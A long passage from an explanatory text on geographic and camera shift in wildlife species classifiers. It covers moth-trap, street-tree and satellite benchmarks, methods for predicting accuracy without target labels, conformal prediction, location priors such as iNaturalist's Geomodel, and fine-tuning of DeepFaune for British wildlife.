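Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024) built the AMI moth collection, which Open-Insect later used, in *Insect Identification in the Wild*. They trained one classifier for each of three regions on GBIF photographs and tested it on pictures from automatic traps in the same region, which attract insects with ultraviolet light at night and photograph them.

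The test pictures come from 22 traps in Quebec, Vermont, Britain, Denmark and Panama. Entomologists labelled 52,948 insects in them, including 14,105 moths, and could name the species of 5,374. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-B, the best of five networks overall. The first column covers only species that also appeared in the traps.

| Region | Public photographs, species | Traps, species | Traps, genus |
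|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 91.7% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Western Europe | 92.5% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Central America | 96.2% | – | 51.9% |

The classifier lost 14.9 points in North America and 9.6 in Europe. These losses differ from the geographic gaps discussed so far because only the species lists are regional. The training photographs come from anywhere on Earth, though mostly from the three regions. The larger change is from photographs in which a person carefully framed the moth to images from a fixed camera, which may record it as a small blur.

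The difference between the two losses does not measure an effect of region either, because the trap hardware and the moths also varied from place to place. Running the American classifier on images from European traps, for species on both lists, would come closer to testing the effect of region.

The trap scores also overstate the classifier's accuracy. They cover only the 38% of moths that an expert could identify to species, and Jain and colleagues removed 16 species missing from the training data.

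In use, a separate model must first separate moths from other insects before the species classifier can identify them. This model was right on 97.8% of public photographs but on 86.5% of trap pictures, and 32% of the insects it called moths were something else. The species classifier would assign each of those to a moth species.

Central America has the lowest score, but also the least certain one. The test pictures come from two cameras over three nights in Panama. The published averages for all five networks, and the variation between training runs, are consistent with a genus-level test of only 52 moths. If so, the standard error would be about 7 points.

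Jain and colleagues attribute the low score to the training set, which is less than a tenth the size of the others. Its size can't fully explain the score, since the same classifier identified 88.6% of public photographs across all 636 Central American species. Missing labels may have contributed. Experts could name most of the Panamanian moths only to genus or family, and some may belong to species outside the 636, such as the 1,724 in Open-Insect's local test.

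### Sharper images, lower trap accuracy

Many moths in the trap pictures are less than 64 pixels across. Jain and colleagues prepared a network for this by randomly shrinking some training photographs to a quarter or half of its input size and then enlarging them again, which blurs the detail. They call this mixed resolution. They also used standard augmentation, which randomly crops and distorts the training pictures. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on North American moths.

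| Input size | Standard augmentation | Mixed resolution | Public photographs | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | no | no | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| 128 pixels | no | yes | 87.4% | 58.4% |
| 128 pixels | yes | no | 89.7% | 67.9% |
| 128 pixels | yes | yes | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| 224 pixels | yes | yes | 93.0% | 68.4% |

Together, the two kinds of augmentation added 20 points on trap images but only 0.2 on public photographs, so a developer who tested only on the public set would have seen little reason to use them.

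The larger input size raised accuracy on public photographs by 3.6 points but lowered it on trap pictures by 3.5. That drop is about three times the variation between training runs, though Jain and colleagues call it marginal. With larger inputs, the network can learn fine wing markings that a small trap picture does not contain. The larger size also made the blurring milder, since a quarter of 224 pixels is 56 and a quarter of 128 is 32.

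The same pattern appears when the network or its training changes. On public photographs, a vision transformer scored 3.7 points below ConvNeXt-B, but on the North American traps it scored 77.4%, slightly above ConvNeXt-B's 76.8%. Training a ResNet-50 from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, and for three times as long, lowered its accuracy by half a point on public photographs but raised it by 2.9 points on the traps.

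### Street trees in 23 cities

Beery, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The Auto Arborist Dataset*, tested how well tree classifiers transfer between cities. They matched public tree inventories from 23 cities in the United States and Canada with street-level and aerial images, covering 2.6 million trees from 344 genera. They trained networks on single cities, on three larger regions and on the whole dataset, and tested each network on a held-out part of every city.

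Training on a whole region instead of one city raised per-genus accuracy by 18.3 points on average, and training on all regions raised it by 21.3, so most of the gain came from nearby cities. Models trained on a single city also tended to work well in nearby cities, and those trained in Seattle, Vancouver or Surrey usually did well in the other two. Models trained on large collections, such as New York's, transferred better on average than those trained on small ones, though no single training city gave the best results everywhere.

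Beery and colleagues then tested whether unfamiliar genera caused the drop in accuracy. They limited the comparison to frequent genera that grow in both the training city and the test city. Accuracy still tended to fall as the mix of genera diverged between the two cities, so unfamiliar genera can't be the only cause.

Label shift doesn't necessarily cause the rest of the accuracy loss. Cities with similar trees tend to have similar climates, and climate also affects how trees look in pictures. A street-level picture from Edmonton is more likely to show bare branches than one from Los Angeles. The supplement to *The Auto Arborist Dataset* also reports that a model can reach the same accuracy with much less training data if the mix of genera is similar, which agrees with the British Columbia model's success in Washington.

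Three cities, including Santa Monica, supplied no training images. The best model, which combined street-level and aerial images, was right on 56.3% of Santa Monica's trees, compared with an average of 77% for the other seven western cities. Santa Monica's per-genus accuracy was only about 4 points below the average for those cities. The model also reached only 58.7% in San Francisco, which supplied training images, so Santa Monica's trees may just be hard to identify.

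### Tree species by continent

*GlobalGeoTree* (Mu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for six continents, but its model classifies trees from satellite images. The model receives 12 monthly images of a patch 50 metres wide, along with climate, soil and location data. It was trained on 6.3 million tree records from 221 countries and territories, so the test compares accuracy across continents included in training and does not measure transfer to a new continent.

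| Continent | Test samples | First answer correct | Correct species in first five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,648 | 20.0% | 49.9% |
| North America | 4,442 | 19.0% | 52.8% |
| Africa | 558 | 17.3% | 56.6% |
| South America | 1,150 | 16.8% | 41.9% |
| Asia | 1,120 | 8.3% | 39.6% |
| Oceania | 812 | 7.6% | 24.8% |

Mu and colleagues link the high scores in Europe and North America to the larger number of training records there, and the low scores in Asia and Oceania to scarce data and a greater variety of species. Africa doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has the highest top-five score.

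The test has only 90 species, so a few of them can determine a continent's result. Ordinary CLIP, not trained on this task, scored 17.2% in Africa and close to 0% elsewhere. Mu and colleagues suspect that it relied on broad landscape features such as savanna. A simpler explanation is that CLIP labeled nearly every sample as the same species, which makes up about a sixth of the African samples. Its overall score of 1.1% matches what a constant answer would get on average with 90 species.

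### BioCLIP 2 and general multimodal models

Models trained on worldwide collections have no single source region, but their accuracy can still vary by region. On moths, the original BioCLIP's accuracy ranged from 24% in northeastern North America to 56% in Central America. This is the opposite of the order expected from the amount of data. Central America had by far the shortest species list, which may have made the task easier.

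*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that BioCLIP 2 had a species accuracy of 54.5% across all test images. Telling the model which kingdom an organism belonged to raised phylum accuracy from 92.5% to 98.5% but hardly changed accuracy at finer levels. Most of the remaining errors are confusions within a kingdom, where the correct species has many near-identical relatives. Because the 54.5% figure pools all the images, it can't show whether such confusions are more common in Brazil than in Britain.

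*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested BioCLIP and four general models small enough to run on a device in the field, using clear iNaturalist photographs and camera-trap pictures of 96 species. All five models did worse on the camera-trap pictures, by 9.6 to 26.6 points. As with the moths, the shift is mainly a change of camera. For the general models, 5.9% to 9.6% of answers were well-formed names that belong to no known organism.

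GPT-5.2 identified 9.5% of the photographs in a test on Colombian vertebrates. The test covered only Colombia, so it can't show whether the model would have done better on a similar set from the United States.

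## Predicting accuracy in a region with few or no labelled images

All the accuracies in the last two sections come from labelled test photographs. A park that has just put up its first cameras has none, but it may have the published source accuracy of several classifiers, thousands of unlabelled pictures and a few hours of an expert's time. Each can help predict target accuracy, but the expert's time is usually the most useful.

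### Source accuracy as a guide

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. For each source dataset they trained many models, varying the network, training time and amount of data, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. The study covered more than 3,000 models, and for most of the shifts the points fell close to a straight line.

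The line is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy A with Φ⁻¹(A), the point on a standard normal curve that has a share A of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. The trend is then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

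Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of two classes, each a round cloud of points. The probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is d/σ, where d is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's boundary and σ is the spread of the cloud. If every distance shrinks by a factor α and the clouds widen by a factor γ in the new data, the probit of every classifier's accuracy changes by the same factor, α/γ. This still holds if the clouds also move, as long as the direction is random and unrelated to what the classifiers have learned.

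The table gives R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

| Dataset and target score | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, macro F1, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, macro F1, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one kind can mispredict the accuracy of the other. Some of the scatter is noise, because many iWildCam species have ten or fewer test pictures. FMoW holds out later years and iWildCam holds out cameras, so these results are only indirect evidence about moving a classifier to a new region, such as from Kansas to Kenya.

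Under some shifts, the linear relationship between source and target accuracy was too weak to be useful. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the target images come from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. When the shift was random noise added to small photographs, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. The trend was also less regular on an earlier version of iWildCam that divided the source pictures differently.

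### A stable ranking with a large gap

A high R² means that source accuracy predicts differences between models, not that the models keep their accuracy. If every model lies exactly on a line with a = 0.9 and b = −1, R² is 1, but the models still lose accuracy outside the source region.

| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Geographic gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 90% | 56% | 34 points |
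| 95% | 68% | 27 points |

The best model in the source region is also the best in the target region, but its accuracy is 27 points lower there. Park staff can therefore choose a model from the source accuracies alone. To forecast that model's accuracy in the target region, they also need a and b, and estimating those directly requires labelled target images and several models.

A single line can also hide differences between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 98 models on the household objects in Dollar Street and GeoDE (*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, 2023). Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose steadily with accuracy on ImageNet (R² = 0.93), but by only about half a point per ImageNet point, compared with about 1.4 points on three standard robustness tests. Dollar Street accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe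 as in Africa, so the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The gap did not widen in this way on GeoDE.

Part of the tripling may come from measuring in percentage points. If accuracy in Africa is always 0.5 lower than in Europe on the probit scale, a model that scores 10% in Europe scores about 4% in Africa, and one that scores 40% in Europe scores about 23% in Africa, so the difference grows from 6 points to 17. Dollar Street scores are low enough for this to matter, since one vision transformer was right on only 23% of the pictures. Most of the widening also seems to occur among weak models, since the difference was already 14.5 points on average for ResNets and only 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

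The loss in percentage points still affects someone using the model in Africa. Newer models have narrowed the differences on GeoDE, but the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street has stayed near 30 points.

Another reason not to rely on a line is that pooling different kinds of target images can create the correlation, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar images where the correlation does not hold. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the search used thousands of models and looked for images that the models most accurate on source images got wrong. The researchers separated out images that were just hard to classify. A search like this will always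 find some failures, so the evidence is strongest where the images have something recognisable in common, such as a habitat.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is common because popular benchmarks lack the most harmful shifts. In the earlier mountain goat example, a model that relies more on rock may score higher in the source region and lower where sheep stand on rock. A benchmark without such a reversal can't reveal the problem. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Volunteers' photographs contain both, though possibly not enough of either to reverse a ranking.

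### Average thresholded confidence

Unlabelled target pictures give a more direct estimate, because the classifier's confidence on them usually falls when they are unfamiliar. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn confidence into a predicted accuracy in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out source photographs and record a confidence score s(x) for each, such as the probability of the top answer.
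2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source photographs with s(x) below t equals the classifier's error rate.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled target photographs. The estimated target accuracy is the share with s(x) of at least t.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 source photographs, and 100 of the 1,000 have a top probability below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 350 of 1,000 target photographs fall below it, the estimated target accuracy is 65%.

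The estimate is correct only if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. Step 2 guarantees this in the source region, and the method assumes it also holds in the target region.

On FMoW, the accuracy estimates were off by 2.7 points on average. Errors were larger when the test contained new subtypes of a familiar class, as would happen if a model trained to recognise bears from images of brown bears were tested on polar bears. On a test made from ImageNet's living things, the average error was 11.4 points with new subtypes, compared with 4.2 when the subtypes stayed the same. Across four tests with new subtypes, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. For wildlife, a new subspecies or winter coat could have a similar effect.

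Missing labels can cause a larger error, because a classifier may be very confident about a photograph of a species it has no label for, such as the coyote that was given a 0.98 probability of being a zebra. In the earlier forest example, label coverage was 55% and accuracy on covered species was 75%, so target accuracy was 41%. Suppose the method estimates accuracy on the covered species exactly, but 40% of the other photographs also score above the threshold and are counted as correct. The estimate is then 0.55 × 75% + 0.45 × 40% = 59%, which is 18 points too high.

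Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures in general. Unlabelled photographs can be used to estimate P_T(x), but accuracy also depends on P_T(y|x), the correct label for each photograph. With the two crows from the first section, a classifier that labels every plain black crow "American crow" is mostly right in Ohio and mostly wrong in France, although the photographs may look the same. A method that uses only the photographs has to give the same estimate for both places, so every method needs an assumption about what has changed.

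### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate Miller and colleagues' line without target labels. The agreement of two models is the share of photographs for which they give the same answer, right or wrong. Where accuracies fell close to a line, agreements between pairs of neural networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept:

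Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Suppose the three pairs among three models agree on 80%, 85% and 90% of source photographs, and on 57%, 64% and 72% of target photographs, respectively. Fitting the line to the probits of these rates gives a = 0.92 and b = −0.60. For a model with 87% source accuracy, the probit is 1.13. The line maps this to 0.44, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of about 67%.

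Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses the target agreements of the particular model. For models h and h′, the average of their two target accuracies on the probit scale should be

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

Each pair of models gives one such equation, and solving the equations together gives an estimate for every model. The method needs at least three models, but they can be versions of one network saved at different points in training.

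The table compares average errors on the two benchmarks discussed above. "Average confidence" estimates accuracy as the mean top probability, and "plain agreement" estimates it as the agreement between two models.

| Method | Error on FMoW | Error on iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| ALine-S | 1.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.5 points | 12.1 points |
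| Average confidence | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Plain agreement | 9.0 points | 7.4 points |

The simplest method did best on iWildCam, but it was off by 66 points on a new version of the ImageNet test set. The comparison also favours the two confidence methods, because Baek and colleagues report whichever result was better, before or after recalibrating the model's probabilities, and someone without target labels could not make that choice.

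An advantage of the agreement method is that users can check whether the agreements fit a line before trusting the estimate. On FMoW the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.995). On iWildCam it was poor (R² = 0.42), and the slope was 0.41 for agreement but 0.70 for accuracy. A park that found such a poor fit would know to distrust the estimate.

The check relies on an observed pattern that may not always hold. Models trained on the same African pictures may all call a coyote a zebra, and their agreement then makes the accuracy estimate too high. They may also make the same mistake on a familiar species if they all learned to recognise it by its background. The iWildCam errors don't include the effect of missing labels, because label coverage there is 100%.

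Newer methods still need assumptions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy on 29 shifted datasets. Many ranked the results well when the shift was artificial, such as added fog, but fewer than half worked well on datasets that differed in how people had collected the images. This is worrying for wildlife images, although nearly all the methods did well on a dataset with changed backgrounds. The benchmark scores only the ranking, so even a successful method could be wrong by many percentage points. *ALSA* (2025) uses the model's raw scores before softmax, and its estimates stayed accurate on artificially damaged images even when the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 30%. The paper also repeats the warning that no method is reliable under every kind of shift.

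### Estimating the new mix of species

If only the mix of species has changed, the classifier's own answers are enough to estimate the new mix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true species. Let C_ij be the share of source photographs of species j that the classifier labels as species i. If each species looks the same in both regions, these shares stay the same, so

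share of target photographs labelled i = sum over species j of C_ij × P_T(j)

There is one equation per species, and solving them gives the target frequencies P_T(j). For two species, A and B, let r be the share of A photographs labelled A, f the share of B photographs labelled A, and m the share of all target photographs labelled A. Then

P_T(A) = (m − f) / (r − f)

The deer and foxes from the first section can serve as a test. The classifier labelled 95% of deer and 80% of foxes as deer, so r = 0.95 and f = 0.80. In the target region it labelled 815 of 1,000 photographs as deer. The formula gives (0.815 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.10, which is the true share of deer. Weighting the source accuracy on each species by its estimated share gives a target accuracy of 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 20% = 27.5%, which is also the true value.

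But the estimate is very uncertain with such a poor classifier. With 1,000 photographs, the share labelled as deer has a standard error of 1.2 points, and dividing by 0.15 raises this to 8 points. If the classifier were right on 90% of each species, the divisor would be 0.80 and the standard error about 1.5 points. When r equals f, the method fails because the classifier's labels contain no information about the mix. Errors in r and f add further uncertainty, especially for species with few source photographs.

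The method also assumes that each species looks the same in both regions and that every target species occurs in the source data. The table shows what happens when either assumption is false. In it, the classifier is right on 90% of deer and 90% of foxes in the source region, and there are 1,000 target photographs.

| Target region | Labelled deer | True share of deer | Estimated share of deer | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
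|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deer, 900 foxes | 180 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but the classifier recognises only 60% of these foxes | 450 | 10% | 44% | 63% | 90% |
| 70 deer, 630 foxes and 300 goats, all goats labelled deer | 426 | 7% | 41% | 63% | 90% |

In the last two rows, the method counts foxes with an unfamiliar coat, or goats that the classifier has no label for, as extra deer. It can't predict an accuracy below 90%, because it assumes that the classifier is still right on 90% of each species. It is therefore better suited to a new season at the same cameras than to a new continent. Lipton and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and other standard images, so their results don't show how large its errors would be on wildlife pictures.

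### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction doesn't estimate the accuracy of a classifier. It gives a list of possible species for each photograph, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. To aim for 90%, the user takes these steps:

1. Take labelled photographs that the model has not trained on, called the calibration set, and calculate 1 minus the probability of the correct species for each.
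2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
3. For a new photograph, list every species whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.92, the list includes every species with a probability of at least 0.08. The zebra photograph from the first section has probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so its list is "zebra, wildebeest".

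In symbols, the guarantee is P(correct species is in the list) ≥ 0.90. It holds for any classifier, but a poor one needs longer lists. It is also an average over all images, so the lists could contain the right name for 95% of zebra images but only 30% of images of a rare antelope.

The guarantee requires the new photograph and the calibration photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Photographs from another region usually break this condition. If the classifier gives the correct species a probability below the 0.08 cutoff in 30% of the target photographs, the lists contain the right name only 70% of the time. Missing labels also limit how often the lists can be right. With label coverage of 55%, even a list of every label would contain the right name only 55% of the time.

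Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured the failure on iWildCam, using 300 calibration pictures and a coverage target of 90%. They also tested corrections that use 300 unlabelled target pictures. Their own method gives some calibration pictures more weight than others. Because the correct species in an unlabelled picture is unknown, the method calculates the scores of all possible species and uses them to set approximate limits on how the correct species' scores are distributed.

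| Method | Lists with the correct species | Average species per list |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 24 |
| Reweighting, limits from the lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 38 |
| Reweighting, limits from randomly drawn labels | 88.2% | 46 |
| Adjusting the threshold for the model's uncertainty | 95.2% | 80 |
| Calibration with target labels | 90.0% | 52 |

Without correction, the lists missed the right species about twice as often as they were designed to. The corrections helped mostly by making the lists longer, and a list of 46 species is of little use to a ranger. Even calibration with target labels needed lists of 52, so the classifier was evidently too uncertain for short lists. A more elaborate correction lowered the share of lists containing the right species to 67.7%. Correia and Louizos warn that their method can do harm when the shift is small or absent, and recommend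 checking for a shift first. In a new country, with species missing from the label set, the shortfall could be much larger than at iWildCam's new cameras.

### A small labelled sample

The cheapest direct check is to draw a random sample of target pictures and have an expert name the species. If the classifier is right on a share p of n independent pictures, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

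With 200 labelled images and 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

| Independent labelled pictures | 95% interval at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 200 | ± 7 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |

An estimate of 53% to 67% accuracy in the new region is precise enough to show that a classifier with a published accuracy of 90% has lost between 23 and 37 points there. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many labelled images, spread over as many sites as possible to keep them close to independent.

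The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0 or 100%. If the classifier is right on all 50 pictures in a sample, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Miller and colleagues used for their accuracy scores, calculates the interval from exact probabilities and gives 93% to 100% for the same sample.

A labelled sample also compares well with the label-free methods. On iWildCam, ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.0 points. If the classifier's accuracy is 60%, a sample of about 60 independent labelled pictures would give the same average error, and 200 would reduce it to 2.8 points. Sampling also requires no assumption about what has changed, and pictures of species the classifier has no label for are counted as errors.

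The same 200 pictures can show why accuracy is low. In the forest example, about 110 would show species the classifier has a label for, and it would name about 83 of those correctly. The park would estimate label coverage at 55%, give or take 7 points, and accuracy on covered species at 75%, give or take 8 points. Missing labels would therefore be the larger problem.

Measuring accuracy on individual species requires more labelled pictures. A sample of 200 pictures spread over 50 species has only four of each on average, and rare species may not appear at all. If a park mainly needs to know whether the classifier recognises rhinoceroses, it should collect and label rhinoceros pictures separately. It should also check a sample of the pictures that the classifier labels "rhinoceros" to estimate how many of those labels are wrong.

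## Ways to reduce the gap and how well they work

A small labelled sample shows how much of a classifier's accuracy loss comes from differences in the mix of species, differences in their appearance, and missing labels. Each remedy reduces only some of these losses.

| Remedy | What it changes | Loss it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by location | The final probabilities | Mix of species, and confusion with look-alikes from elsewhere |
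| Fine-tuning on local images | The weights and the label set | All three, for species with local photographs |
| Repeated adaptation at one site | The weights | Mix and appearance at that site |
| Broader training data | The starting weights, sometimes the labels | Appearance, and missing labels if new species are included |
| Training meant to ignore region | The quantity that training minimises | Appearance |

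Among the other remedies already mentioned, image augmentation added 20 points on North American moth traps, text descriptions added about 3 points for WildIng, and a larger label set raised accuracy from 62% to 86% at the edge of Kibale.

### Location as evidence

Location can correct for the mix of species without any change to the image classifier. For a photograph x taken at a known place, Bayes' rule gives

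P(y|x, place) = P(x, place|y) × P(y) / P(x, place)

Now assume that, among photographs of one species, the picture does not depend on the place. Then P(x, place|y) = P(x|y) × P(place|y). Applying Bayes' rule to each of these factors, and dropping everything that is the same for all species, gives

P(y|x, place) is proportional to P(y|x) × P(y|place) / P(y)

The classifier supplies P(y|x). A second model, called a range model here, supplies P(y|place), and P(y) is the species' share of the training photographs.

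Leaving out the division by P(y) can change the answer. The earlier blurred photograph fits species B three times better than species A, but the classifier gives A odds of 3 to 1 because A was nine times as common in training. If the two species are equally common at the new place, the correct odds for A are 3 × 1 / 9, or 1 to 3. Without the division, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the program names the wrong species.

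The assumption that image and location are independent given the species is never quite true. White wagtails, for example, have black backs in Britain and grey backs on the European mainland. A classifier that has learned to associate snow with the black-capped chickadee has already used some geographic evidence, so adding latitude counts part of that evidence twice.

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) built an influential early geographical prior, described in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*. A small neural network turns longitude, latitude and date into a list of numbers, then compares it with a learned list for each species to give that species a score. Training raises the score of a species where someone recorded it and lowers the scores of all other species there. It also lowers every score at random points on the globe. This method assumes that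 a species is absent wherever nobody has recorded it, which Mac Aodha and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They also treat all species as equally common in training, so they leave out the division by P(y).

| Test photographs | Image alone | Image and location |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017, 5,089 categories | 63.6% | 70.5% |
| iNaturalist 2018, 8,142 categories | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| 500 bird species, real locations | 70.1% | 71.8% |
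| The same birds, locations simulated from eBird records | 70.1% | 79.6% |
| 100 everyday objects | 50.2% | 50.7% |

The two rows for birds use the same photographs, but one uses real locations and the other simulated ones, and the results differ by almost 8 points. About 40% of the photographs had no real location, and the rest came from all over the world, although the species are common North American birds. The simulated locations matched each species' recorded range, so they made the method look better than it was on real data. Adding the date improved accuracy by less than a point in every test. A stronger classifier with larger input images still gained 11 points from location on the 2018 validation photographs, compared with 12 for the original classifier.

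Range models have a practical advantage in regions with few photographs because they can learn from records without pictures, such as bird sightings or museum specimens. But the accuracy gains from range models are averages over photographs with the same geographic bias as the training records. None of the tests held out a region, so they don't show how well range models work where records are scarce.

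### Range models in iNaturalist and SpeciesNet

iNaturalist introduced its own range model, the Geomodel, in 2023, and trained it on the platform's observations and an elevation map. The image classifier alone put the right species first for 75% of observations. Weighting its answers by the number of nearby observations on a one-degree grid raised this to 83%, and weighting by the Geomodel raised it to 87%. Climate Change AI's *Mapping Species From Crowdsourced Data Using Machine Learning* (2023) reports a rise from 75% to 82% for similar models on 40,000 species.

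The 87% may not describe the current system. A user reports in *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* that version 2.22 introduced a new technique that performed about 3% worse than the old one.

iNaturalist uses the Geomodel in two ways. The relative probability of each species at the location changes the ranking of the suggestions. A cutoff on the same probability then decides which species count as "expected nearby", and the default list shows only those. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the program drops this limit if no visually similar species is expected nearby. In the 2023 evaluation, the limited list kept the correct species for 94 of every 100 observations.

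SpeciesNet's country list, described earlier, is a stricter filter. A similar list would have caught some mistakes by the European classifier DeepFaune, which reported a raccoon and a chamois in photographs from Britain (*Standing on Open Shoulders*). A country list doesn't help distinguish species that live in the same country, such as roe and fallow deer. It also doesn't remove every geographic error. When Fergus ran SpeciesNet with the correct country set, it still assigned some African antelopes to the deer family, probably because the filter had replaced an excluded deer species with its family.

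### Correct records that a filter hides

Invasive and vagrant species are outside their recorded range, so a range model lowers the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a grey squirrel reaches an island where people have recorded only red ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the photograph a 95% probability of showing a grey squirrel, or odds of 19 to 1. If the range model rates red squirrels as 1,000 times as likely there, the odds for grey fall to 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%.

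This weighting is sound if grey squirrels really are that rare on the island, because most photographs with such scores would then show red squirrels. It improves average accuracy but misses the animal a conservation officer most needs to know about. A sharper photograph could still overcome the weighting if its scores favoured grey by more than 1,000 to 1, whereas no photograph can overcome a filter that deletes every species missing from a list.

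iNaturalist measured the trade-off on 2.1 million dragonfly observations. The Geomodel ranked them by how unusual their locations were, and an expert checked the top 223. Of these, 197 had the wrong name and 26 were correct, including a slaty skimmer in Colorado that extended the species' known range. Deleting all 223 would have removed about eight errors for each correct record. Among the 365 most unusual hoverfly observations, 73% had the wrong name, so a filter would have removed fewer than three errors for each remaining record.

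Gaps in the records cause similar mistakes within a species' normal range. The Geomodel flagged a highland meadowhawk in Haiti as unusual, but the dragonfly expert did not consider it unusual. In *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a user complains that the program suggested *Malacothamnus orbiculatus*, a shrub nobody had recorded in Sequoia National Park, and left out the related *Malacothamnus fremontii*, which has many records there. Regions with few observations will have more of these gaps, so the filter is least reliable where the image classifier also tends to be weakest.

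Garden plants also complicate the use of location. *Better use of location in Computer Vision suggestions*, an iNaturalist announcement, explains that the platform had avoided demoting species not seen nearby, partly because of gardens full of ornamental plants. iNaturalist later trained the Geomodel on cultivated plants as well as wild ones. This helps gardeners, but it also makes a South African protea "expected" in California, so the filter no longer rules out the protea when the photo shows a wild shrub there.

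Flagging unusual records for review keeps them visible. iNaturalist offers a tool for this. One user, commenting on iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, looked at the 20 most unusual records in Alaska and thought that 18 were probably errors and two might be interesting discoveries.

A range filter can't add a label that the classifier lacks. For the coyote that a savanna classifier called a zebra with 98% confidence, a filter set to Arizona would remove zebra, wildebeest and impala, leaving no name. SpeciesNet's fallback to "animal" is useful here because it replaces a wrong name with a vague but correct one. If the label set also included the domestic dog, dog would be the only label left, and the program might report the coyote as a dog with complete confidence.

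### Fine-tuning on British wildlife

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new photographs. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes how DeepFaune-UK adapted DeepFaune, which more than 50 French partners helped build. The new model has 28 British classes, and its training set contains 42,719 cropped pictures of animals. Fergus replaced the classifier's final layer and trained only that layer for five passes through the data. He then also adjusted the last four of the network's 24 main blocks, using a much lower learning rate to preserve the results of its earlier training.

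Training the released version took 48 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The card alone used about 0.19 kWh in each repeat run. Labelling took more effort than training, since the collection of annotated images took a decade to assemble, although the paper does not quantify that effort. A second version, v1.3, used the same photographs but started from a newer DeepFaune classifier and took 107 minutes to train.

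The test used 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a British volunteer project, covering 14 species and empty scenes. In the table, "Exact name" counts only the correct species as a match, while "Broad name" also accepts groups that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel". The last column uses broad-name scoring on 1,850 photographs from contributors whose pictures had no known overlap with the training data.

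| Model | Exact name | Broad name | Broad name, no known overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

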